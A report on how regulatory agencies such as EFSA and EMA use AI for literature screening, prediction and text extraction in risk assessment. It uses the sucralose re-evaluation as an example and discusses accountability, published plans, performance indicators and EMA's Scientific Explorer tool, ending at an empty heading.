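# AI in Scientific Risk Assessment at Regulatory Agencies and Who Answers for the Conclusions

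## How agencies assess risk and who answers for the result

Before a sweetener, a pesticide or a medicine reaches the market, a public agency usually has to judge whether it is safe. In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) does this for food and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for medicines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medicines and most food. Much of the work consists of reading: staff and outside experts search the scientific literature, go through the files that companies submit, copy out figures and weigh studies that disagree. In recent years agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this reading, from programs that sort abstracts to language models that summarise studies and draft text. The agencies say that people remain responsible for the conclusions. How far that assurance can be relied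 on depends on who does which part of the work, who signs it, and what kinds of mistake the software makes.

### The four steps

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which founded EFSA, defines the basic terms. A hazard is an agent in food, or a condition of food, that could harm health. Risk depends on how probable and how severe that harm is. Risk assessment is the scientific process that leads from hazard to risk, and Article 3 divides it into four steps: hazard identification (what harm the substance can do), hazard characterisation (at what dose it does harm), exposure assessment (how much people take in) and risk characterisation (whether real intakes come near a harmful dose).

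The sweetener sucralose (E 955) recently went through all four steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked EFSA to re-evaluate every additive permitted before 20 January 2009. A company, Aegis Holding, had also asked to use sucralose in energy-reduced or no-added-sugar fine bakery wares, at up to 700 mg per kilogram. Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2026) answered both requests in *Re-evaluation of sucralose (E 955) as a food additive*, on behalf of EFSA's Panel on Food Additives and Flavourings, a standing group of scientists.

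Hazard identification began with 3,228 references. Reviewers screened all of them by title and abstract and 1,381 in full text, which left 110 toxicity studies to check for bias, 62 in animals and 48 in humans. Two reviewers rated each study independently, and software converted their ratings into a quality tier. Castle and colleagues report that the reviewers sometimes disagreed with the tier and changed it, giving their reasons. After this check, 27 animal studies and 37 human studies remained. The Panel found one adverse effect likely, which was lower body weight in rats on high doses.

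The Panel considered DNA damage separately. In rats, a test for DNA damage called the comet assay gave positive results in the stomach, colon and liver. But a mutation test in mice found no increase in mutations in those tissues, and the most relevant animal tests for chromosome damage were also negative. The Panel thought oxidative stress was a plausible indirect cause of the comet results, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive proof. It concluded that sucralose as a food additive raises no concern about DNA damage.

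For hazard characterisation, the Panel used a two-year rat study to estimate the dose that lowers body weight by 15%. It chose 15% instead of the usual 10% because about half of the weight difference seemed to come from rats disliking the taste and eating less. The Panel used the lower confidence limit of the estimate, 55 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, as the reference point.

Assessors then divide such a figure by a safety factor. The default is 100, roughly 4 × 2.5 for differences between rats and humans and 3.2 × 3.2 for differences among humans. In each pair, the first number covers how the body absorbs and processes a substance, and the second covers how sensitive the body is to it. The Panel argued that sucralose probably lowers weight by acting directly on the gut, so that absorption does not matter and the first number in each pair drops to 1. That leaves 2.5 × 3.2 = 8, or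 3.2 alone if humans are no more sensitive than rats. The candidate limits are therefore 55 / 8 and 55 / 3.2, or about 6.9 and 17.2 mg per kilogram of body weight. The existing acceptable daily intake of 15 mg per kilogram lies between them, and the Panel saw no need to change it.

EFSA estimated exposure to sucralose using 44 dietary surveys from 22 member states and data from companies and governments on how much sucralose foods contain. The first calculation gave unrealistically high intakes from sweetener tablets. The consumption records peaked at whole numbers, very probably because survey-takers had entered the number of tablets in a field meant for grams. EFSA asked the providers of the 16 surveys concerned about this. Seven confirmed the mistake and nine had not replied. EFSA corrected all 16, assuming that a tablet weighs 0.085 g. In the scenario that the Panel considered most appropriate,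 a consumer always buys the product with the most sucralose in one food category and average products in the others. The highest result in this scenario was for toddlers, with a 95th percentile intake of 14.3 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, which means that one toddler in twenty consumes more than this.

Risk characterisation compares the two numbers. Since 14.3 is below 15, the Panel found no safety concern at current uses. It could not reach a conclusion on the bakery request. A 2024 study by the chemist Hellwig had indicated that sucralose can pass chlorine to other molecules in food during baking above 180°C, and nobody had data for the whole range of baking processes.

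The margin is small and depends on judgement at several points. If the Panel had chosen the factor of 8, the highest toddler estimate would have been about twice the limit. With the default factor of 100, the limit would have been 0.55 mg, which even average intakes in many surveys exceed. For a scenario in which the foods contain the legal maximum, the opinion reports 15.2 mg for toddlers at the 95th percentile, although the Panel concluded that no scenario for current uses went above 15. The Panel has replies to most of these points. It considers all its exposure estimates too high, and it found no new adverse effects since the last evaluation in 2000. A calculation alone does not produce these reasons, so someone has to be able to give them when asked.

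### Assessment and decision

The European Union's regulation separates risk assessment from risk management. Under Article 22, EFSA supplies the scientific opinions on which EU measures rest. Article 6 requires risk assessment to be based on the available scientific evidence and to be independent, objective and transparent. Article 3 treats risk management as a distinct process in which authorities weigh policy options, consult interested parties and, if need be, choose controls. Risk managers must take the results of the risk assessment into account, but they may also consider "other legitimate factors" and apply the precautionary principle, which allows provisional measures while the science is uncertain. The Commission, the member states and, for some laws, the European Parliament, rather than EFSA, decide matters such as whether bakers may use sucralose.

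The Panel therefore ends its sucralose opinion by advising the Commission to consider a lower limit for lead, separate limits for two chlorinated impurities, and the formation of unwanted compounds when people fry or bake with sucralose at home. In *sucralose heating above 120c can produce substances that are harmful to health*, the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) notes that earlier assessments of additives have led to higher or lower maximum levels and, in some cases, to the withdrawal of an authorisation.

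Legislators set up this division in 2002, after the BSE and dioxin scandals, to keep science apart from political and commercial pressure. The division also matters for AI, because the officials who turn an opinion into law have not read the 3,228 references. They are poorly placed to notice that one is missing, so they depend on the assessors to catch it.

### How EFSA makes an opinion

EFSA starts work on an opinion when the Commission, the Parliament or a member state sends it a mandate, which is a question with terms of reference, or when a company submits a dossier of studies in support of an application. EFSA can also take up a question on its own initiative. The sucralose case combined a mandate and an application. There was no new dossier for the re-evaluation, so EFSA issued public calls for data, and trade bodies such as the International Sweeteners Association sent studies, several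 of them new genotoxicity tests. The company supplied a dossier for the bakery use. EFSA had put its draft methods for assessing sweeteners out for public comment in 2019, well before the Panel reached its conclusions.

Three groups then do the work, as *Safety of Garcinia mangostana L. (mangosteen) peel extract as a novel food* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2026) describes. EFSA staff provide scientific support, including data collection, data analysis and literature searching. A working group of experts drafts the assessment, and the panel reviews and adopts it. The tasks best suited to AI, especially searching and extraction, therefore fall to the staff. A panel member who wants to know why a paper is missing from the evidence has to ask the working group, which has to ask the staff.

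EFSA describes adoption as a collective decision in which each member has an equal say, so that no single expert can unduly influence it. Article 28 of the European Union's regulation makes the panels responsible for the opinions and lets them act by majority. A member who disagrees can write a minority opinion, which Article 38 obliges EFSA to publish alongside the panel's opinion. Article 37 requires the experts to act independently of outside influence and to declare their interests every year and again at meetings. EFSA's 2024 policy on independence is stricter. Nobody who works for, or holds investments in, a company that EFSA's work affects may sit on a panel or working group, and a two-year waiting period follows consultancy or other paid work in the panel's field. EFSA explains in the policy that its work relies heavily on experts' judgement, so it has to know whose judgement it is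 using.

EFSA then publishes the opinion in the *EFSA Journal*. EFSA (2026) counted 477 articles in the journal in 2025, well over one per calendar day. That volume explains a good part of the interest in faster reading. EFSA (2026) also reported that 94% of its publications met the target of 28 working days after adoption. The sucralose opinion took longer, as the Panel adopted it on 10 December 2025 and it came out on 17 February 2026.

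### Whose names are on it

Under EU law, as the mangosteen opinion states, "the Scientific Panel is the author of the scientific output". The title page of the sucralose opinion also lists 36 people after the Panel's name, including 16 Panel members and 20 others who worked on the assessment.

*Review of EFSA Authorship Principles II* (Healy and das Neves, 2026) explains how EFSA's authorship rules have changed. Healy works for the *EFSA Journal* and das Neves is EFSA's chief scientist. Until a first review in 2016, EFSA credited opinions to panels and named individuals only in the acknowledgements. Under the 2026 rules, authors must make a substantive contribution in four areas: designing the work, drafting or critically reviewing it, giving final approval, and being accountable for its integrity. Someone who plays a significant part in both design and drafting or review but does not meet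 all four criteria is a contributor. Others who helped significantly are acknowledged. Anyone who declares a competing interest cannot be an author, but the publication must show what that person contributed. The rules also cover computer code that EFSA publishes, where authorship depends on substantive work in development, testing and validation.

A language model might well do enough drafting to satisfy one of these criteria. It could not approve a text or be accountable for one, so the rules make the people who sign responsible for its share of the work. Healy and das Neves do not expect the published author lists to change much, but they expect readers to benefit from more detail about who did what.

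When the FDA reviews a new drug, staff reviewers in each discipline, such as medicine, statistics and toxicology, write and sign their own memos. Supervisors add their agreement or dissent, and a senior official signs the letter that approves or refuses the drug. FDA employees therefore both assess the risk and make the decision. If a reviewer misreads a trial, the signed memo shows who made the mistake, whereas at EFSA the whole panel would be responsible because its members adopt the text together.

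### Accountability, responsibility, liability

Agencies use "responsible" and "accountable" almost interchangeably, which makes their assurances about AI hard to test. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability more strictly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that publishes its data without ever having to answer questions about them is transparent but, by this definition, not accountable.

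An EFSA panel fits this description of an actor fairly well. It has several forums: the Commission that asked the question, the company whose product is at stake, other scientists, and national agencies, with which EFSA must try to clarify or resolve scientific disagreements under Article 30. The panel explains its conclusions in its opinion, which for sucralose includes the search terms, the ratings of individual studies and the reasons for the safety factor. The consequences are weaker, and the firmest ones EFSA describes concern hidden interests. If an expert leaves out information that would have revealed a conflict, EFSA can open a breach-of-rules procedure, and where it imposes a measure it also re-examines the output to see how far that person influenced it. The consequences of an honest scientific mistake are mostly reputational. The accountability in EFSA's authorship criteria fits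 Bovens's description less well, because Healy and das Neves name neither a forum nor a consequence, which makes it closer to a promise to stand behind the work.

Responsibility for a task is different from accountability for the conclusion. The staff member who runs a literature search is responsible for running it properly and answers to a manager, but will probably never have to defend the opinion in public. Legal liability determines who must pay for or repair the damage when a court finds that someone has caused it unlawfully. Under EFSA's founding regulation, EFSA itself is liable for damage that it or its staff cause in their duties. If a screening program had discarded the Hellwig paper and the Panel had cleared sucralose for all fine bakery wares, the person who set up the program would have been responsible for the search, the Panel would have been accountable for the conclusion,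 and quite possibly nobody would have been liable.

Explanation is the part of accountability that AI strains most. A panel can justify leaving out a study if somebody recorded why. If the only record is that a model gave the abstract a low score, the panel still has to answer for the omission but can do little to explain it.

### Three kinds of AI

The agencies use three kinds of system, which go wrong in different ways.

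Classifiers can sort documents by relevance. People label a set of abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns which patterns of words go with each label and uses them to score new abstracts. Staff choose a cut-off and read the abstracts that score above it. In the sucralose assessment, such a program would have fit most naturally at the start of hazard identification, where reviewers reduced 3,228 references to 1,381. Classifiers can also help in exposure assessment by matching entries in dietary surveys to standard food codes. When they screen studies, the dangerous error is leaving out a relevant one, which readers of the finished opinion cannot easily detect.

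Predictive models estimate properties that nobody has measured. The most common in toxicology are quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a chemical's toxicity by comparing its molecular structure with those of chemicals already tested in laboratories. Agencies use them mainly for hazard identification. For hazard characterisation, they also use related models that simulate how a body absorbs and breaks down a substance. Other models estimate intake for exposure assessment.

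The assessment of the sweetener sucralose shows how assessors weigh model predictions, and in each case a person could explain how the output was used. Castle and colleagues ran QSAR models, and a second tool that looks for structural warning signs, on sucralose's impurities and breakdown products. Most of the molecules fell outside the models' applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which a model's predictions are reliable, so the Panel disregarded those results. The second tool also raised an alert for sucralose itself, which the Panel overruled because laboratory tests were negative. The one warning that was consistent across the models was that a chlorinated furanone, which forms when dry sucralose is heated in sealed tubes, would damage DNA. No laboratory data existed to contradict this. The Panel accepted the prediction as a sign of potential harm but dismissed the practical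 concern because Hellwig had not detected the compound under baking conditions.

Large language models (LLMs) produce text, and can summarise a study, answer questions about a dossier, copy doses and group sizes into a table, or draft a paragraph of an opinion. They can be used in all four steps of a risk assessment. They can extract animal data for the first two steps and consumption data for the third, and they can draft the reasoning of the fourth, where choosing a word such as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" is a scientific judgement. Their characteristic error is the hallucination, a false statement or invented source written as fluently as the true ones. A reviewer can catch it only by going back to the original document, which is work the tool was supposed to save.

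### Measuring the errors

Tests of classifiers and predictive models report results in a few standard measures. The table gives invented numbers for a program that screens 1,000 abstracts, of which 50 are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program keeps | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Program discards | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant abstracts that the program keeps (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of irrelevant abstracts that it discards (855 of 950, also 90%). Precision is the share of kept abstracts that are relevant (45 of 140, or 32%). The same measures apply to a toxicity model, with "toxic" in place of "relevant". A false negative is then a toxic chemical that the model classifies as nontoxic.

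Precision depends on how rare the relevant items are. If 500 of the 1,000 abstracts were relevant, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of 90%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when relevant items are rare. A program that discarded every abstract in the table would be 95% accurate but would find none of the relevant ones. Staff can usually raise sensitivity by lowering the cut-off, but they will then have more irrelevant papers to read.

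A program with low sensitivity misses relevant studies, which can change a conclusion, while low precision wastes time. For sucralose, 110 of 3,228 references, about 3%, reached the check for bias. A program with 90% sensitivity for those studies would have missed about 11 of them. Sensitivity counts every relevant paper equally, but the effect on the conclusion would depend on which 11 were missed. One exploratory study of baking was enough to stop the Panel from clearing a new use. BfR's 2019 recommendation that EFSA look closely at what happens when sucralose is heated gave some protection against missing a paper in that case, but not every gap in the evidence gets such a warning from another agency.

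## EFSA's published plans and reported progress

### The 2022 roadmap

EFSA began exploring AI for risk assessment in 2017 and published two papers about it in 2022. Cavalli and colleagues wrote the first, a theme paper. Bersani and colleagues followed with a roadmap for AI in evidence management, the work of finding, sorting and appraising studies. The roadmap runs to 2027, the last year of EFSA's current strategy.

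Gallani (2024) listed the roadmap's three aims for 2027 in *Artificial Intelligence at EFSA*, a presentation to the agency's Management Board. EFSA would make a larger body of evidence accessible, make its risk assessments more trustworthy, and use "human centric" AI closely combined with human expertise. The first aim makes the second harder to reach, because the more references a search returns, the more assessors depend on software to discard most of them. The search for sucralose already returned 3,228 references.

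The roadmap has ten use cases, which EFSA sorted by how it would obtain the tools. It planned to buy tools for six: checking terminology in data collection, finding search keywords, screening abstracts, removing duplicate references, summarising text, and grouping the findings of studies. For a seventh, improving the quality of its scientific outputs, it would buy a tool and adapt it. For the last three, it would have tools built through grants or procurement: finding possible experts, selecting experts, and detecting earlier appraisals comparable to a new one. Gallani's slides give no costs for these options.

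The division makes commercial sense. Anyone who reviews literature has to remove duplicates, so there is a market for software that does it, but few organisations need help choosing toxicologists for a working group on sweeteners. However, the vendor of a bought tool usually controls its training data and updates, and EFSA would have to run its own tests to learn how well it handles toxicology papers. Expert selection is probably the most delicate item on the list, because a tool for it would affect who the experts are and not just, as with screening, which studies they see.

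Gallani dates the roadmap to October 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Text summarisation was then a modest item on a list of six purchases. An LLM can now attempt nearly everything on that list, and one general-purpose assistant can screen, summarise and draft in a single session. That makes it harder to manage AI one use case at a time, because the same product may be harmless for one task and risky for another.

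### From a task force to a standing board

In January 2024 EFSA set up an AI Task Force to find small steps it could take to benefit from AI. Its job was to support an internal network of interested staff, identify the IT investments that AI would require, and help write internal guidelines in line with those of EU oversight bodies such as the European Ombudsman and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The task force finished in December 2024 and handed its work to new governance bodies, which EFSA describes in its September 2025 policy document, *AI@EFSA*.

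*AI@EFSA* describes compliance and accountability as prerequisites for using AI in the agency's core processes, including the analysis of evidence that applicants submit or that EFSA collects through literature reviews and contractors. The AI & Innovation Board, one of the agency's standing bodies, regularly briefed a group of national data specialists during 2025, according to EFSA's *2025 Annual Report of the Advisory Group on Data* (2026). Eleven member states belonged to the group in 2024, and Gallani listed a white paper on AI among its planned work. Under EFSA's *AI Use Case Registration and Risk Assessment* (2026), process owners or heads of unit are accountable for registering AI use cases in their areas.

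The Management Board had received a short note with Gallani's slides in December 2024. In it, EFSA (2024) said it would avoid the "black box" problem by ensuring that "all AI-driven decisions can be traced back to robust, verifiable data". It also said that AI tools were already reducing the time spent finding and summarising information, and would reduce it significantly. The note contains no figures, target or date for either promise.

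### The pressure for speed

Much of EFSA's interest in AI comes from its backlog. According to its *Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025), which the Management Board adopted in December 2025, the agency had about 1,375 open scientific questions, or requests for scientific advice. It closes around 600 a year and aims to keep the backlog to no more than a year's work. The total excludes 1,548 health claims for plant products, which have waited over ten years for a decision by risk managers. For regulated products, such as additives, enzymes and pesticides, EFSA's 2023 baseline is an average of 925 days (about two and a half years) between receiving a dossier or national report and publication.

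In an open letter to EFSA, companies complained that this puts Europe at a "competitive disadvantage", according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025). Much of their criticism concerns the Transparency Regulation, a 2019 law that made more of the studies behind applications public and gave both EFSA and applicants new administrative duties. Euroseeds' *Industry letter to EC on urgent action for efficient risk assessment* (2025) asked the European Commission to review that law and reduce the burden. The Commission also wants faster assessment of pesticides. EFSA (2025) reported that stakeholders at a 2025 forum consistently called for a faster system that preserves high levels of protection.

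EFSA estimates that the growing volume of evidence, together with new criteria such as hormone disruption and the effects of chemical mixtures, reduces its output by about 3% every year, or 18 questions out of 600. Any gains from AI would have to offset this loss before the queue got shorter.

Nikolaus Kriz, EFSA's executive director since September 2025, has made speed the main priority. He told BakeryandSnacks, in *EFSA's new boss* (2025), that faster risk assessments were "my lighthouse" and promised them "without compromising our scientific excellence". In June 2026 he told the Spanish news agency EFE that demand exceeds EFSA's capacity and that EFSA was looking at automation to free its scientists for scientific work. *La EFSA ve una situación "segura" con los residuos de pesticidas* (Delgado, 2026) also reports him saying that EFSA wants to apply AI in a "safe and validated" way, and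 that AI will strengthen the scientists but never replace human judgement.

Whether EFSA can keep that promise depends on what counts as judgement. Choosing a safety factor of 3.2 or 8 for sucralose is clearly a judgement, and EFSA has announced no plan to automate such choices. Deciding that a paper on baking is irrelevant to a sweetener's safety is also a judgement, though a small one that staff make thousands of times. Screening software saves time by making some of these small decisions in place of staff. Kriz's assurance therefore holds more clearly for an opinion's conclusions than for the selection of evidence used to reach them. It would be easier to test if EFSA listed the decisions it reserves for people.

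### The plan for 2026–2028

EFSA has three priorities for these years: speed, innovation and "joining forces" with national bodies. In 2025 it called the innovation priority "digitalisation via AI". In the plan, it writes that AI "has moved from experimentation to regulated deployment" across the EU food safety system. In its activity report for 2025, EFSA (2026) gives a more modest account of its own work, describing a series of pilots to integrate AI and LLMs into its operations, staff training, and clearer responsibilities for monitoring, compliance and innovation.

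EFSA's most important commitment for 2026 is to "implement AI systems to augment automation of scientific tasks" within risk assessment. It also plans to use standard templates, tools and AI to make its systematic reviews more uniform. To make its data "ready for AI", it is finishing a catalogue of its data, adding descriptions, improving quality and controlling access. The other uses of AI are administrative, so an error in them would rarely reach a scientific opinion. They include parts of procurement, handling outside enquiries and modelling the audiences for EFSA's public communication.

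The plan also covers AI that EFSA does not control. Applicants increasingly use AI to generate data, design studies and prepare dossiers, and EFSA says it must be able to audit, reproduce and benchmark these submissions. This may be harder than checking its own screening tool, which it can choose and test. EFSA may learn which model a company used only from the dossier, and that model may no longer be available when an assessor wants to rerun the analysis.

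EFSA aims to be "AI ready" towards the end of 2027 but does not define the phrase. For details, it refers to a passage on digital transformation. The passage describes pilots of AI-enabled analytics, common platforms for applicants and assessors, and easier access to data, but gives no test for judging whether the agency is ready.

EFSA's published budgets for its Data & Evidence programme do not show how much it spends on AI. EFSA lists staff and budgets for each of the programme's 24 projects, but only one project description mentions AI. That project will explore ways to group chemicals so that assessors can consider their combined effects. It will look at QSAR models and AI-supported data extraction, among other methods, with €400,000 and the equivalent of 1.8 full-time staff in 2026 and 2027. If it succeeds, EFSA has provisionally budgeted €1.6 million for a follow-up in 2028 and 2029.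 A larger project, with €1.35 million and about 15 full-time equivalents, will rebuild the systems EFSA uses to collect and analyse data. AI tools would benefit from that work, but EFSA would need most of it anyway.

EFSA explains its slow start by saying that its extra investment in digital tools went into the infrastructure that the Transparency Regulation required rather than into simplification, automation and AI. It finished the main technical changes for that law only in 2023, two years after the date of the AI roadmap.

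EFSA expects to keep closing around 600 questions a year, with only limited increases in particular areas over the medium term, and does not assume that AI will transform its output. It plans for staff to fall from 606 in 2027 to 593 in 2029, partly because ten temporary contracts end in 2028, and it hopes that automation and reassigning posts will reduce the resulting gaps.

### What EFSA measures

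The table sets EFSA's main promises on AI and speed beside the measures it uses. Where no indicator fits, it gives the nearest one.

| Promise | Due | Measure and target | What EFSA reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accessible evidence (roadmap) | 2027 | No AI target. Nearest: satisfaction with data access, 80% | 73% in 2024, up from 50% in 2019–2020 |
| More trustworthy assessments (roadmap) | 2027 | No AI target. Nearest: satisfaction with risk assessment, 85% | 65% in 2024, down from 80% in 2019–2020 |
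| Human-centric AI (roadmap) | 2027 | None | AI pilots and stronger governance in 2025 |
| AI Task Force | December 2024 | Three tasks, no numbers | Finished; work handed to new bodies |
| Much less time on finding and summarising information | No date | None | Reductions under way, without figures |
| AI systems for scientific tasks | 2026 | No AI target. Nearest: efficiency gains worth 12 full-time staff in 2026 and 15 in 2027 | 4.1 in 2024 |
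| "AI ready" | Towards the end of 2027 | Undefined. Nearest: Digitalisation Index, 72% | 45% in 2024, up from 28% in 2021 |
| Structured data for regulated products | 2027 | Availability of structured formats, 65% | 41% in 2024, the same as in 2021 |
| Faster assessment of regulated products | End of 2026, 2027 and 2029 | Cuts of 15%, 20% and 40% from the 2023 baseline of 925 days | "Positive trend" in early results for 2025 |
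| New strategy for 2028–2034 | June 2027 | Adoption by the Management Board | Preparatory work began in 2025 |

None of the indicators in the plan's appendix concerns AI specifically. The gains in staff time include those from every kind of simplification, such as better software for organising meetings. Even the target for 2027 is only 15 posts, about 2.5% of the planned staff. The Digitalisation Index could rise substantially without any use of AI in scientific assessments. EFSA lists two productivity indicators, one for regulated products and one for general scientific advice, as "to be defined". These would have come closest to showing whether new tools let the same people do more.

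EFSA has a firm baseline and clear targets for speed, but its measure of speed reveals little about the effect of AI. EFSA counts calendar days, including "clock stops", when work on a question pauses because the applicant has yet to supply data. By June 2025 the average clock stop lasted 165 days, up from 135 in 2022, and two-thirds of the questions that had a clock stop in 2024 had more than one. A 20% cut from 925 days would save 185 days, and avoiding one average clock stop would save 165 of those without AI.

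EFSA seems to agree that incomplete dossiers cause delays. It expects the largest short-term gains from dossiers that are right the first time, because 27% of the questions in the assessment phase were on hold for applicants. EFSA is upgrading a platform on which companies and assessors run the same analyses of microbial genomes, so that it sends back fewer dossiers for missing data. A language model that checks dossiers for gaps before submission might also help. Both tools would help applicants prepare their dossiers, whereas the tools in the 2022 roadmap mainly help EFSA read the literature. EFSA says that meeting the 40% target for 2029 will also require regulatory changes and the support of the Commission and the member states.

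A faster or slower average in 2027 would therefore not show whether AI had worked. Output has the same problem. EFSA closed 610 questions in 2025, up from 550 in 2024 and just below its target of 613. It attributes the rise to new panels having settled in, efficiency initiatives for feed additives, enzymes and novel foods, and more outsourcing. It does not list AI as a cause, and 610 is almost exactly the average since 2020.

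EFSA's quality indicators are more troubling. For scientific assessments, they measure the timeliness of adoption and publication. Separate indicators cover partners' satisfaction and the number of citations. If a screening tool began to miss one relevant study in ten, none of these figures would necessarily get worse, and timeliness might improve. EFSA has other safeguards, including its panels and a certified quality-management system, and errors in finished opinions are hard to count. Still, a manager who watches these indicators will see the benefits of a faster tool sooner than its mistakes.

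Planning documents are good evidence of what an agency intends, what it will pay for and whom it has put in charge. They can also be used later to check whether a project finished on time. They cannot show how accurate a tool is or whether it changed an opinion. That requires comparing the tool with experts on the same papers, or repeating an assessment without it to see whether the conclusion changes.

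### Tools in use

Outsiders are most likely to encounter AI at EFSA through machine translation. Gallani told the Management Board that people translate the fixed parts of the website, such as menus, the glossary and selected content, while software translates changing content that is not sensitive. The system covers all 24 official EU languages and some others. EFSA introduced it partly in response to the European Ombudsman's 2020 recommendations, and Gallani reported a jump in traffic for the newly added languages. EFSA warns visitors that many pages are automatic translations and that the English version is the reference text.

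This kind of machine translation is a fairly safe use of AI. Readers know that a machine produced the text and can open the original with one click, and a Hungarian or Portuguese toxicologist can spot a mistranslated term without special access. AI used in a literature review has few of these protections.

Gallani's first scientific example under the heading "the roadmap in practice" was AI support for abstract screening. The next was critical appraisal, in which reviewers judge how far they can trust each study. Gallani showed a PDF with highlighting, presumably meant to direct the reviewer to the relevant passages. Highlighting is less risky than screening because the reviewer still has the whole document, although someone in a hurry may read only the highlights. The presentation includes no error rates for either use.

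The 2025 pilots with LLMs went further than the 2021 roadmap could have foreseen, but EFSA describes them in a single sentence of its performance overview. A pilot can mean a dozen staff trying a chatbot on old dossiers or a tool that already drafts text for live assessments. Either way, an agency-wide summary is of little use to an applicant or scientist who wants to question a particular opinion. They need to know whether AI was used for a specific search or table in that opinion, which version was used, and who checked the result.

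### The next strategy

EFSA has begun planning beyond 2027. In September 2026 it published a position paper on the scientific capabilities and investments it thinks regulators will need to keep pace with changes in the food system, as Food Safety Magazine reported. *EFSA sets out scientific priorities for food safety, innovation and AI* (Nicolle, 2026) describes the paper as a roadmap for the next decade, with six pathways for risk assessment to respond to innovation, climate change and emerging technologies. Industry has read the paper mainly as a guide to future requirements for new products.

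*European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets out priorities to keep pace* (Astley, 2026) also highlights EFSA's call to sustain scientific expertise as products such as cultivated meat and precision fermentation arrive. This call fits the agency's complaint that its work has grown faster than its staff. Expertise also matters for the use of AI, because a reviewer must understand fermentation to correct a model's errors in interpreting a fermentation study. Saving money by employing fewer specialists would weaken the check on which Kriz's assurance depends.

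A position paper is not binding unless the agency turns it into commitments. EFSA's Management Board is due to adopt the strategy for 2028–2034 in June 2027, drawing on an external evaluation of the agency, and EFSA will launch it at a conference in Parma that September. The three aims of the AI roadmap and the goal of being "AI ready" both run to the end of 2027. The board will therefore have to set the next AI goals about half a year before the deadline for the current ones. If EFSA keeps to its usual calendar, it will not publish its activity report for 2027 until spring 2028.

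## Plans and AI inventories of other agencies

EFSA's register of AI use cases is internal, so outsiders learn about its tools mainly from plans and annual reports. The EU's medicines regulators publish a workplan with dates and a yearly report on AI, and US federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses. Outsiders can therefore check these agencies' use of AI more closely than EFSA's, although all of these documents are the agencies' own accounts.

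### The medicines workplan

EMA evaluates medicines together with national agencies, such as Sweden's Medical Products Agency and Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. A joint body, the Network Data Steering Group (NDSG), plans their work on data and AI. It adopted its first workplan in March 2025 and revises it every year. Comparing EMA's *NDSG workplan 2025-2028* with its *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026) shows which commitments were rescheduled.

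| Deliverable | Date in the first plan | Date in the 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for responsible AI | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 |
| Common AI terminology | Q2 2025 | Q3 2026 |
| Framework for sharing AI tools | Publish in Q2 2025 | Implement in Q4 2026 |
| AI research priorities | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 |
| Revised research priorities | Q2 2027 | Q4 2028 |
| Scientific Explorer extended to assessment reports | None | Q1 2026 |
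| SPC Reader | None | Q4 2026 |
| Scientific Explorer extended again, AI assistants deployed | None | Q2 2027 |

The terminology was delayed by five quarters and the revised research priorities by six. Other items were closer to schedule. According to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), the group adopted the framework for sharing tools during 2025, and a new forum with industry, due in the third quarter of that year, first met in November. These delays are ordinary for a network of this size, and they are visible because the plan names each product and the quarter it is due. EFSA has not defined its goal of being "AI ready", so a delay in reaching it would not be visible in the same way.

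The revision also dropped the first plan's separate strand for experimentation, which had test cycles of up to six months, tied to the research priorities, from the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 plan only lists "innovation cycles" on a timeline, without describing them. The remaining dates are for publications, launches, training and events. None requires the network to reach a given level of accuracy or save a given amount of time, so EMA could meet them all with a tool that works badly.

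The SPC Reader shows why a target for accuracy would be useful. An SPC, or summary of product characteristics, is the official document that tells doctors or vets how to use a medicine. EMA's slide presentation *Artificial intelligence in the veterinary domain* explains that the tool takes an SPC in any language and turns it into structured data in English, in the format of the EU's database of veterinary medicines. EMA lists as a potential advantage that this "eliminates the risk of discrepancies" between the documents and the database. The tool would remove typing errors, but it could also create discrepancies, for example by misreading a dose.

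### Scientific Explorer

EMA's best-documented AI tool is Scientific Explorer, a search engine launched on 4 March 2024. Companies developing a medicine can ask EMA how to design their studies, and the agency answers in a scientific advice letter. EMA launched the tool so that assessors could find what it told earlier applicants in similar cases, which used to mean searching a large archive. It covers advice letters on human and veterinary medicines and now also the public assessment reports that accompany a human medicine's first authorisation. Only EMA staff, committee members and national agency staff with access to the underlying platform can use it.

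EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), a set of answers to frequent questions, explains how the search tool works. EMA wrote a fixed list of prompts, each asking for one kind of regulatory or scientific information. An OpenAI language model, running in EMA's secure cloud, applies them to each document and extracts the answers. The search engine then covers these extracts, the full text and the procedural records. An assessor who finds a promising letter opens the original, and no text written by the model goes into a new procedure.

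This design makes the model's work easier to check than a chatbot's. The prompts are the same for every document and every user, so EMA can test them in advance. Staff from EMA and national agencies did so by extracting the same information by hand from a set of documents and comparing the results. They scored each type of extraction with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

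They reworded prompts where necessary to raise their scores. The final scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, which EMA takes to show "a high degree of precision and reliability".

The scores are good, but they do not show how much relevant information the prompts miss, which matters most for a search tool. A prompt that made no false extractions but found only 80% of the relevant information would also score 0.89. EMA does not report precision and recall separately, or the number of documents. It also does not say whether staff tested the reworded prompts on new documents. If they tuned and scored the prompts on the same letters, the scores are probably somewhat too high.

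EMA trains users before they start and strongly advises them to check what they find against the source documents. This check should catch a wrong extract. It is less helpful when a letter never appears in the results, although a user may still find it through the full text. Missing a precedent could lead EMA to give two companies inconsistent advice, but that is usually less serious than missing a toxicity study, so Scientific Explorer is a sensible place to start.

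### The Observatory reports

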